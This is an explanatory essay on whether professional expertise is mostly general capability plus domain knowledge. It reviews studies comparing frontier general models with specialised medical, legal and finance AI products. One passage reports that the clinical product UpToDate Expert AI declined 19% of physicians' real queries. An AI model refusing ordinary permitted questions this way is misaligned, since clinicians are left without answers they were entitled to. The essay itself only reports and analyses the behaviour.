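# Is Professional Expertise Mostly General Capability Plus Domain Knowledge?

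## What does it mean to say expertise is general capability plus domain knowledge?

Professional expertise is the ability to do the work of a field such as medicine, law or finance reliably, to the standard that competent practitioners expect of one another. On one account, most of it is general capability, meaning whatever a person or AI system has that raises performance across many unrelated tasks. Nearly all the rest is domain knowledge, meaning the facts, rules and concepts of a field that someone can write down, such as drug interactions or the elements of a contract. This account has drawn new attention because of general models, the language models that companies train and sell for all uses. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. The most capable general models, called frontier models, have repeatedly caught up with or passed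 AI systems designed for a single profession, and some people infer that a capable reasoner with the right facts is already most of an expert.

### One prescription, five ingredients

Suppose a woman of 82 has both atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold, and the usual protection is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. According to *Standard- Versus Reduced-Dose Apixaban and Vitamin K Antagonists*, kidney disease raises the risk of stroke, which the drug helps prevent, but also the risk of bleeding, which the drug makes worse. Her doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, and if so, which one and at what dose.

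Part of this is domain knowledge that anyone can look up. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* says that in atrial fibrillation, the dose of the anticoagulant apixaban falls to 2.5 mg twice a day when the patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine level (a sign of how well the kidneys filter) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. If the woman weighs 72 kg and her creatinine is 1.6, she meets the age and creatinine conditions and gets the lower dose. If she were being treated for a clot in her lung instead, these conditions would not apply, and she would get 10 mg twice a day for a week, then 5 mg twice a day.

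But looking things up is not enough. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* points out that guideline committees largely write as though each patient had a single condition. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* describes how Boyd and colleagues applied the guidelines for five chronic conditions to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman, which put her on a potentially harmful regimen of 12 drugs in 19 doses a day. Someone has to notice that the guidelines conflict and work out which to set aside. Evidence is also scarce for the hardest decisions. Warfarin, an older anticoagulant, cut strokes by 62% in the main trials, but Ajmal and Winkelmayer (2025), in *Atrial Fibrillation in Advanced CKD*, found very little trial evidence on people with kidney disease. Researchers generally leave dialysis patients out of trials, and *Additional Stroke Risk Factors Beyond the CHA2DS2-VA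 Score in Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation* finds no clear guidance on which drug to choose for them. Reasoning from healthier people to such a patient draws on general capability, and a lawyer faced with conflicting precedents would use much the same skill.

The doctor must then run the consultation. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a task in the right order and to the right standard. In *Management reasoning scripts*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) studied ten videos of staged consultations and inferred that doctors work from "management scripts", ready-made mental sequences that connect treatment options with the steps for choosing one. With a good script, the doctor explains the condition, lays out the options and their drawbacks, and stops where the patient has to choose. In one of the least effective consultations, the doctor may have had all the facts right,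 but fluently gave the reasons for treatment, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects, arranged a follow-up and ended the visit before the patient had spoken. Ten staged videos are limited evidence of how doctors think, and Cook and colleagues concede that they could not reliably tell automatic from deliberate thinking by watching.

They also rated knowledge of local systems ("how things actually get done") as important as knowledge of the disease. Local knowledge is knowledge of one institution, client or place, such as a hospital's referral routes or a firm's precedents, and it includes the individual patient's circumstances. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* describes a diabetic whose diagnosis is not in doubt and for whom all the biomedical evidence favours several insulin injections a day, but who lives alone and has arthritis too severe to inject herself.

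Tacit knowledge, an idea usually traced to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people use but cannot state or have never written down. Gabbay and le May found in 2004 that clinicians generally decide by "mindlines", internal guidelines that they pick up from colleagues and reinforce in one another, rather than by consulting written guidelines. *10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) reviews the work that followed. A doctor's sense that a particular patient will stop taking her tablets might be knowledge of this kind. Procedural, tacit and local knowledge overlap. For example, a referral route may be in the staff handbook or known only to a receptionist, and once someone writes it down and shares it, others can use it much like any other fact.

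### The thesis and its rival

The strong form of the thesis is that, given enough general capability and domain knowledge, the rest of expertise, which is procedural, tacit and local, adds little or comes quickly with practice. The weak form is that general capability and domain knowledge explain most of the differences in performance, though the rest can still matter somewhat. A brilliant newcomer with a full library who is still mediocre after five years in the job would count against the strong form but be compatible with the weak one. If such people were common, the strong form would be false.

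Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), comes close to the thesis in saying that general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once they are large enough to take in text, images or data from specialty domains. The condition matters because it means that general models still need the domain material. A 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, treats the pattern as unsurprising and gives it as one big reason why Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, quickly rejects many proposals. The thesis appeals to AI researchers partly because of Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power have tended to beat human insight built in by hand.

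The rival view is that the remainder is a lasting, separate ingredient, which people acquire only by doing the work and AI systems only by training on records of that work. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) opens its discussion with the claim that clinical expertise "emerges through foundational training and specialization". The system it describes, Neuro-VL, learned from nearly one million brain-imaging studies from routine care and outperformed frontier models at diagnosis and report writing. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on a mixture of web text and patient records from one New York hospital system. They then trained the models further on specific tasks, including predicting which patients would be readmitted and which insurance claims would be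 denied. A version with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat general models up to 70 times larger that had received the same further training.

These results fit the rival view. But scans and patient records are mostly private, so a defender of the thesis can reply that the general models may only have lacked data, which would not show that expertise requires anything beyond general capability and domain knowledge. This reply works only if what models learn from the records could be written down. At least part of it was not specific to one hospital, since the hospital model of Jiang and colleagues also worked in an outside health system.

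### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about this thesis often shift between three claims, any one of which can be true while the others are false. The composition claim is that expertise consists mostly of general capability and domain knowledge. The prediction claim is that measures of these two best forecast who will perform well. Hiring researchers report the accuracy of such forecasts as a validity coefficient, the correlation between scores on a hiring test and later job performance. The design claim is that the best AI system to build or buy for professional work is a general model, perhaps one given the relevant documents.

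The composition claim could be true even if the prediction and design claims were false. Suppose a hospital's doctors all came through the same hard selection and the same exams. Even if expertise consisted only of general capability and domain knowledge, neither would predict which doctors will do well next year, because the doctors hardly differ in them. Workload or effort would be a better predictor. If the hospital also could not let patient records leave the building, the best model to buy might be a small specialised one that runs on its own machines.

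Suppose tacit skill is indispensable, but every doctor acquires it during the same years of supervised training. Differences between doctors would then depend on general capability and knowledge, so the prediction claim would hold even though the composition claim failed. A general model without that training could lack the skill and perform worse than a system trained on thousands of real cases, in which case the design claim would also fail.

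The design claim could also be true on its own. Even if tacit skill were essential and the main difference between good and mediocre doctors, and no AI system had it, a general model could still be the best one to buy, because its developer spends more on it and updates it more often than a medical vendor can. A referee suggests something similar in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for a comparison of medical AI products by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, and adds that specialised models might regain the advantage if progress in large general models slowed.

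Some arguments about how to design AI systems have little to do with the nature of expertise. Wasi (2026), in *Position*, calls for specialised biomedical systems on the grounds that errors can kill, data are scarce, and clinicians need to understand how a system reached its answer. That last need could favour a specialised system even if general models were more accurate. Wasi's formal proof is less persuasive because it assumes that specialised models are more accurate at their own task, which is the point in dispute, and compares a general model's errors over many tasks with a specialised model's errors on one. In practice, the best choice may vary with the question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence, a medical AI product, but takes tricky cases to a general model.

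### Performance as a function of the ingredients

A small equation makes the disagreement more exact. Let G stand for general capability, K for domain knowledge and R for the procedural, tacit and local remainder, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P be the quality of the work. With invented weights,

P = 20G + 30K + 50GK + wR

The term 50GK is an interaction, which means that reasoning ability and knowledge each add more when the other is greater. Leaving R aside for now, we can compare a strong reasoner who knows less with a weaker reasoner who knows more.

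| | G | K | 20G | 30K | 50GK | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoner, less knowledge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 63 |
| Weaker reasoner, more knowledge | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 27 | 22.5 | 59.5 |

The strong reasoner wins by 3.5 points but would lose 37 to 36 without the interaction. Even with the interaction, a strong reasoner whose knowledge fell below about 0.55 would lose. If each gained another 0.1 of knowledge from a library, the strong reasoner would gain 7.5 points and the weaker one 5.5, so on these numbers easy access to facts widens the gap.

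Adding the remainder back can reverse the ranking. If the strong reasoner is new to the hospital (R = 0.2) and the weaker one is a veteran (R = 0.8), the veteran performs better once w exceeds about 6, which is small compared with the other weights. On the strong form of the thesis, either w is tiny or R rises quickly in anyone with high G and K, whereas on the rival view w is large and R rises only with years of practice. The weak form is about how much R varies within a profession. If everyone in the profession has an R of 0.8, the remainder explains none of the differences between them, however large w is.

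The equation probably favors the thesis too much by letting general capability make up for any missing piece of the remainder. A good treatment plan is useless if it depends on a clinic the hospital closed last year. The equation also assumes that someone can measure P. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* observes that diagnosis often has a single right answer, while the choice of treatment often has no single right answer. Evaluators therefore tend to mark treatment choices against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts, and the result depends partly on which criteria the experts thought to include.

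### Ways to specialise an AI system

A purpose-built system is an AI system designed for one field or task. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sort the methods for building one by whether they change the model's parameters. The most thorough method is to train a model from scratch on domain text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) lists this as one option for a hospital, along with continuing to train an existing general model or adapting one to the task. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model*, give BloombergGPT, a finance model, as a prominent example of a specialised model. Such models do not consistently outperform general ones in newer comparisons, although the survey concluded that they do.

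Developers usually save money by starting from a base model, an existing model that they train further or build a product on. In continued pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word, as in its original training, but on medical or legal text. In fine-tuning, they show it example questions with good answers. Medical experts wrote or checked the examples for Google's Med-PaLM, but expert time is expensive, so many teams collect answers from a stronger AI model instead. Developers can also let the model attempt tasks, grade the attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaMed, a medical model, learned this way from simple rules for marking multiple-choice answers. Fine-tuning and learning from graded attempts are both part of post-training, the training that follows the first large pass over text.

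Other methods leave the model unchanged. Retrieval fetches documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's context, which is all the material it has for the task. Developers may also connect the model to tools, such as a dose calculator, or build a workflow that takes it through fixed steps with checks between them.

Continued pretraining and retrieval mainly add domain knowledge, though retrieval can also add local knowledge if it fetches the hospital's own documents. Training on graded attempts is better suited to teaching procedural knowledge, while a workflow encodes the procedure in ordinary software. Training on real case records might teach some tacit knowledge. None of these methods has to remove general capability, so a purpose-built system differs from narrow AI, which is designed to be competent in only one domain.

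### Two kinds of comparison

To find out what specialisation adds, a researcher can take one base model and test it with and without the specialisation. Many published comparisons instead set a specialised product against a general one with a different base model. Write P(B, S) for the performance of base model B with specialisation S, P(B, 0) for the same model without it, and P(B′, 0) for a rival general model. Then

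P(B, S) − P(B′, 0) = [P(B, S) − P(B, 0)] + [P(B, 0) − P(B′, 0)]

The gap between the products is the effect of specialisation plus the gap between the base models, which can be much larger than the effect of specialisation. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow both calculations for MedGemma, Google's medical version of its small general model Gemma 3. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

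| Test | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B (its base) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (large general model) | Same-base gap | Product gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 64.1 | 52.4 | 93.9 | +11.7 | −29.8 |
| MedXpertQA, harder text questions | 14.2 | 11.6 | 43.1 | +2.6 | −28.9 |
| EyePACS, photographs of the retina | 64.9 | 14.4 | 27.7 | +50.5 | +37.2 |

Specialisation helped on exam questions, but the specialised model still lost by a wide margin. On retinal photographs, specialisation helped so much that a small model beat a far larger one. The developers had trained on other parts of the MedQA and EyePACS collections, which inflates the results in those two rows. The gain was modest on MedXpertQA, which the developers did not use in training.

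Comparisons of clinical AI products with frontier models have given contradictory results. Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three frontier models. Physicians rated the answers to 100 real clinical queries on a four-point scale, without knowing which system had produced each answer. The frontier models scored 3.52 to 3.62 and the clinical products 3.17 and 3.24, according to the *Peer Review File*. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), however, physicians rated OpenEvidence above newer frontier models, which the paper attributes to engineering and customisation. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped collect the data for a preprint with this finding and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

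Even a flawless version of either study would not show the effect of specialisation. A referee of the Vishwanath study objected that the clinical products ran through web pages, with hidden instructions and their own retrieval, while the researchers queried the frontier models directly. Another pointed out that the clinical products are themselves language models at their core. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) found that most of the medical models they tested did no better than several general ones. They did not conclude that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in generation, scale of training and overall capability. A fair product comparison is still the right test for a hospital that must choose a product now.

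Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, ran the same-base test, comparing ten medical language models with the models they were built from. They chose the best prompt separately for each model and its base, since a prompt tuned to one can handicap the other, and checked whether each difference could be chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and lost in 56.7%. Results can also depend on how answers are scored. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight small models further on German medical text and tested them during training. An AI judge's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens (word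 fragments), while accuracy on exam questions reached that point after 3.5 billion. With so few models the difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but the pattern suggests that a model can start to sound like a doctor before it has learned much more medicine.

A null result in a same-base test does not prove that domain knowledge is unimportant. Most of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues examined had been trained further on public biomedical articles, which may well have been in the base models' training data already. Extra training seems to help more when the material is new to the model. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), leaving out the extra training on patient records lowered accuracy on all four hospital prediction tasks. But the gain may be narrow. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*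 (2026), neither MedGemma variant did better than plain Gemma 3 on photographs of wounds.

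## Do general models beat specialised AI in medicine, law and finance?

Most claims that general models beat specialised AI rest on product comparisons, which don't separate the effect of specialisation from differences between the base models. A long enough run of wins by general models would still be some evidence for these claims, because the makers of specialised products can choose a good base model and then add documents and workflows to it. But the results are more mixed than is commonly thought, especially in medicine.

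### Three frontier models against two clinical products

The best-known comparison began as a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a much-revised version on 12 June 2026. In that version, researchers from the hospital system NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in which a model writes the next reply and a judge marks it against a rubric.

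TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the two public tests, and the *Peer Review File* gives the physicians' average ratings on the real queries. The researchers included Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, only in the test on real queries.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
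|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The frontier models took the top three places every time, but their margins varied widely. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. On HealthBench, the smallest gap between a frontier model and a clinical product was more than 14 points.

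The real queries are the best evidence in the study. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and all twelve ranked the frontier models above the clinical products. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Averages over 100 queries can be reliable even when single ratings are not, so the low agreement weakens the result less than it might seem.

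UpToDate's low average may reflect its refusals more than gaps in its medical knowledge. It declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the frontier models declined 1% to 3%. If every refusal got the lowest possible mark, the answers UpToDate gave averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. The low score may be fair to the product, since a refusal doesn't help a doctor, but it is weak evidence about how much medical knowledge the system can draw on.

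OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. Their supplementary data make this doubtful. When they sorted the raters' notes on low-scoring answers, they counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence and between two and four by each frontier model. The notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards, so the counts are rough. The systems did not differ significantly on the raters' separate yes-or-no flags for harmful content and invented facts.

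### The referees' objections

One of the journal's referees complained that the HealthBench part of the first version was circular, because OpenAI had made the test, its GPT-4.1 did all the marking, and its GPT-5 came top. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by having three models from different companies do the marking and taking the majority verdict. But the three judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were also the three frontier models being tested. The referee thought the new marking was an improvement but still somewhat circular, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

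Both referees raised contamination, meaning that the test questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. MedQA and HealthBench are public, and frontier developers release new models more often than medical vendors do, so their models have had more chances to be trained on the answers. The authors could not rule this out. They added the real queries partly because nobody had published them.

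The decision to query only the clinical products through web pages was harder to defend. The researchers replied that those products had no API, which would have let software query them directly and control their settings. They also refused to match the answers for length and format, because they considered layout part of what a clinician gets. That is a good defence of a test for buyers, but not of a test of which system has more medical expertise.

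The researchers' reply to the referee's question about model versions shows that the comparison was also uneven in timing. Between the two versions of the paper, they switched to newer frontier models, which they queried in February 2026. They had run MedQA and HealthBench on the clinical products between September and November 2025, and apparently tested those products again only on the real queries. Some of the gap on the public tests may therefore be due to a few months of progress.

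OpenEvidence went much further than the referees and demanded a retraction. Spichak reports that the company alleged the authors had asked for an API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. The authors stand by the study and their disclosures. The company also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary matters of style, Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering*. In one example the company gave, OpenEvidence lost 20% for not using a particular email header.

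OpenEvidence's objection to exam questions is less convincing because the company has relied on them itself. Kucharski points out that it had earlier announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after the dispute began, it unveiled a model called Darwin that scored 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

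### A second study, with OpenEvidence ahead

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*. Less than two weeks later, Jean Feng and colleagues posted *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in the second week of June 2026. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialty, choosing the better answer or a tie on each of five dimensions.

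The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. OpenEvidence's average lead over all three rivals in the main analysis was 24.7 points on accuracy, 29.6 on clinical utility and 38.8 on source quality. It was the only system with a positive score on every dimension.

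Despite OpenEvidence's 25-point lead, physicians judged it more accurate than Claude in only 38.1% of comparisons. In the rest, they saw no difference or preferred Claude. OpenEvidence's lead on source quality is hard to interpret, because physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned.

Besides paying the physicians, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions and emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians. Only 1.2% completed it, and just over half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, though by a smaller margin. None of the authors works for the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance and ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, whereas the NYU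 group did not publish all of theirs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Each study took its real questions from people who had chosen one kind of tool, either general or specialised. NYU's clinicians were using a version of GPT, and Feng's questions came from users of OpenEvidence. Doctors may well take different problems to each kind, as Adam Rodman does when he looks up doses in one and takes hard cases to the other. In a *JAMA* study of 271 million questions that clinicians asked OpenEvidence, 33.1% were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, according to a French-language post, *OpenEvidence* (2026). A company that sees those questions every day can tune its product to them.

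Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that his colleagues' queries were short and that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than one sentence.

The choice of questions cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored far below all three frontier models on it. Feng and colleagues put 187 HealthBench questions to their physicians, and OpenEvidence came first again, leading by 14 points on accuracy. That lead was smaller than the one on its own users' questions, so the source of the questions probably matters somewhat, but something else must have reversed the ranking.

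One possible explanation for the conflict is that the raters judged different things. The NYU physicians rated clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst. Feng's raters did not, but two of their five dimensions, source quality and verifiability, concerned references, which OpenEvidence is marketed on. Both studies measured accuracy and completeness. They may conflict only mildly on accuracy, since the NYU researchers describe OpenEvidence's correctness as "comparable" to that of the frontier models, although elsewhere in the same replies they report the same two tiers on all dimensions.

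The systems also differed. Feng's group used OpenEvidence's API to avoid the formatting errors and cut-off text that can come from copying answers out of a web page. Copying from the web page may have contributed to OpenEvidence's poor mark for clarity at NYU. By the time of Feng's study, OpenEvidence had also had four more months of development, and two of the three frontier models were newer. GPT-5.5 came last on every dimension, perhaps partly because its answers were short. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two.

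The marking of HealthBench also changed, from AI judges using a rubric to specialists comparing pairs of answers. When Feng and colleagues had the three frontier models judge the same pairs as the physicians, the models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best. This makes it less likely that AI judges are simply biased towards general models. The main possible explanations left for the different results are the rubric, the interface and the product versions, but nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

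A hospital choosing a product can reasonably conclude that general models and clinical products are close enough for details like these to decide which does better. A third test, NOHARM, which measures harmful advice, favoured the clinical products. We can learn even less from these comparisons about whether expertise is mostly general capability plus domain knowledge, because the makers of the clinical products do not disclose which base models they use. If OpenEvidence is a capable general model with excellent retrieval from the medical literature, its win in Feng's study would support that thesis.

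### Law

In law, the clearest evidence comes from Harvey, which sells specialised AI mostly to law firms and published its own test in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). Its lawyers based the tasks on time entries, the records lawyers keep to bill clients. The tasks include drafting a board resolution and finding contradictions in a set of trial exhibits. Each task has its own rubric, with points for what a good answer must contain and deductions for faults such as invented material. An answer that earned 16 of 20 available points and lost 2 for an invented citation would score (16 − 2)/20, or 70%.

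Harvey's custom system scored 74% on BigLaw Bench in August 2024. The leading general models of the time scored about 60%, according to the company's later *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). The general models were also much worse at citing the documents they relied on, and they often made up sources when Harvey's staff told them to give some.

That lead was gone by May 2025, when Harvey (2025) announced that seven models outperformed its original system and that it would offer models from Anthropic and Google alongside those from OpenAI. Harvey had built the seven models into its own platform and optimised them for it, so this was not quite a case of general models beating a specialised one, as people sometimes describe it. In the notation used earlier, the result was P(B′, S′) > P(B, S). Both the base model and the specialisation around it may have improved.

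In February 2026, Harvey reported that base models had reached 90% without its platform. By its figures, customisation added roughly 14 points in 2024, while a year and a half of progress in base models added 30. This fits the company's reasons for changing course. Harvey wrote that because general models had become much better at basic legal reasoning, it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, incorporating each firm's knowledge and working with users. In the terms of the thesis, it had stopped trying to add general capability and was working on procedural and local knowledge.

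Harvey has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, but the trend is believable because a vendor gains little by announcing that general models have overtaken its old product. A more serious doubt is whether the improvement was purely general, since Harvey also says it used the benchmark to help AI companies make their models better at law. Some of the 30 points could therefore reflect legal training.

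A system that scores 90% can also leave a good deal of work unfinished. Harvey notes that a system completing 80% of the work at each of three steps completes only about half overall (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports the same effect on newer, harder tests. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, the best plain model met about 83% of the criteria in June 2026, but the leading system met every criterion on only about 7% of matters in May and 25% in October. On LegalReasonBench, no model completed a single matter in full. These results don't show whether a specialised system could complete the remaining work.

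LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, claims that its product beats general models. *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark* (Melli, 2026) describes the company's test, which covered 21 types of contract provision and used 3,282 head-to-head reviews. According to the company's account for Artificial Lawyer, *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don't* (2026), its product came first on all 21 and finished 87 Elo points ahead of the runner-up. In Elo, a rating system from chess, that lead implies winning about 62% of the time. The lead over the best GPT model was more than 400 points, which implies a win rate of about 91%. LegalOn's product also took 2.3 seconds per contract, against 40.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. The company chose the task and ran the test, as Harvey had in 2024, and it probably would not have published a loss. Still, contract review against fixed guidelines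 is narrow and repetitive, so careful engineering plausibly helps.

A 2026 Singapore legal benchmark seems to point the other way, but its scores come second-hand from *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, an anonymous post on an Indian legal forum. The post puts GPT-5.6 Sol first with 39.2%. Lucio, a legal product, came second with 27.5%, ahead of the general search tool Perplexity. Harvey, another legal product, scored 7.8%, close to Singapore's LawNet AI. The writer takes the results as a defeat for specialisation. If the scores are right, though, the spread among legal products was larger than the gap between the best of them and GPT-5.6 Sol.

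Whether AI beats lawyers is a separate question from whether general models beat specialised ones, though people often cite both comparisons in the same argument. In a Stanford study, AI answers beat law professors' answers in 75% of blind comparisons. The evaluation company Vals AI tested three legal products and ChatGPT on legal research. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that both types matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy. Such results are evidence of how much of a lawyer's work AI can do. They would support the thesis about expertise only if the winning system had no legal specialisation and the questions required more than legal knowledge and reasoning.

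### Finance

The standard example in finance is from 2023, when GPT-4, with no special training in finance, outscored the specialised BloombergGPT on most of the financial text tasks researchers tested. BloombergGPT was smaller and from an earlier generation, which could explain most of GPT-4's lead.

More recent finance tests tend to compare general models with one another. Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark tests them on research questions about company filings, and APEX-Agents, which the data company Mercor released in January 2026, includes tasks written by investment bankers. Neither included a finance-specific model at launch. A high score on either would show that general models can do some of an analyst's work, but not whether the same base model would do better with more financial training. The evidence that general models win in finance therefore comes mainly from one old and uneven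 comparison.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | Design | Winner | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath and colleagues, public tests | Products; newer frontier models against older clinical answers | General models | Very little, since dates, access and possible contamination all differ |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, real queries | Products; physicians rate each answer alone | General models | Which answers physicians rate higher on questions first put to GPT |
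| Feng and colleagues | Products; specialists compare pairs of answers | OpenEvidence | Which answers specialists prefer on questions first put to OpenEvidence |
| Harvey, 2024 | Custom system against plain models of the same period; vendor's test | Harvey | Roughly, the value of customisation at that time |
| Harvey, 2025 | New models inside Harvey's platform against its 2024 system | New models | Progress in base models, plus any in the platform |
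| Harvey, 2026 | Plain models of 2024 against those of 2025 | Newer models | Progress in general models, including any legal training they received |
| Melli | Product against general models; vendor's test | LegalOn | The value of a product built for one narrow task |
| Singapore benchmark | Products; scores second-hand | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing firm |
| Stanford law professors | AI against people | AI | Whether AI matches experts, with no test of specialisation |
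| BloombergGPT and GPT-4 | Models of different size and generation | GPT-4 | Mostly the gap between base models |

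## Does the bitter lesson explain why general models catch up?

General models don't win every comparison with specialised products, but they have gained ground quickly. On Harvey's legal test, plain models rose from about 60% to 90% in a year and a half. Many AI researchers would put this down to the bitter lesson, that general methods beat built-in human knowledge in the long run. Sutton drew this lesson from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

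For Sutton, a general method is one that keeps improving as computing power grows. He names two: search, in which a program works through possible moves or solutions, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own attempts. His argument depends on the falling price of computation. Computing power is roughly fixed within a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. Sutton grants that researchers could in principle both add human knowledge and develop general methods, but he thinks that in practice time spent on one is lost to the other, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

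His cases come from games and perception. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. Search succeeded at Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced methods that looked for features researchers had chosen, such as edges.

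All of these tasks have a clear measure of success, and that may matter as much as the computation. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* makes this objection to the management scholar Ethan Mollick's suggestion that AI agents could learn an organisation's work from its outputs alone, since most organisations struggle to define good work. The same post cites Stockfish, the strongest chess program, as a counter-example to Sutton. Stockfish overtook Leela, which had learned chess by self-play, after its developers combined a fast search with a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's. But Stockfish still uses both search and learning, so it is better evidence against the idea that the largest model always wins, which Sutton's essay doesn't claim.

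### MYCIN and the knowledge principle

Applied AI was once based on nearly the opposite view, that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows about its domain and only secondarily from how it reasons. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, held this view, and he and Douglas Lenat later called it the knowledge principle. Engineers followed it when they built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules gathered from long interviews with specialists.

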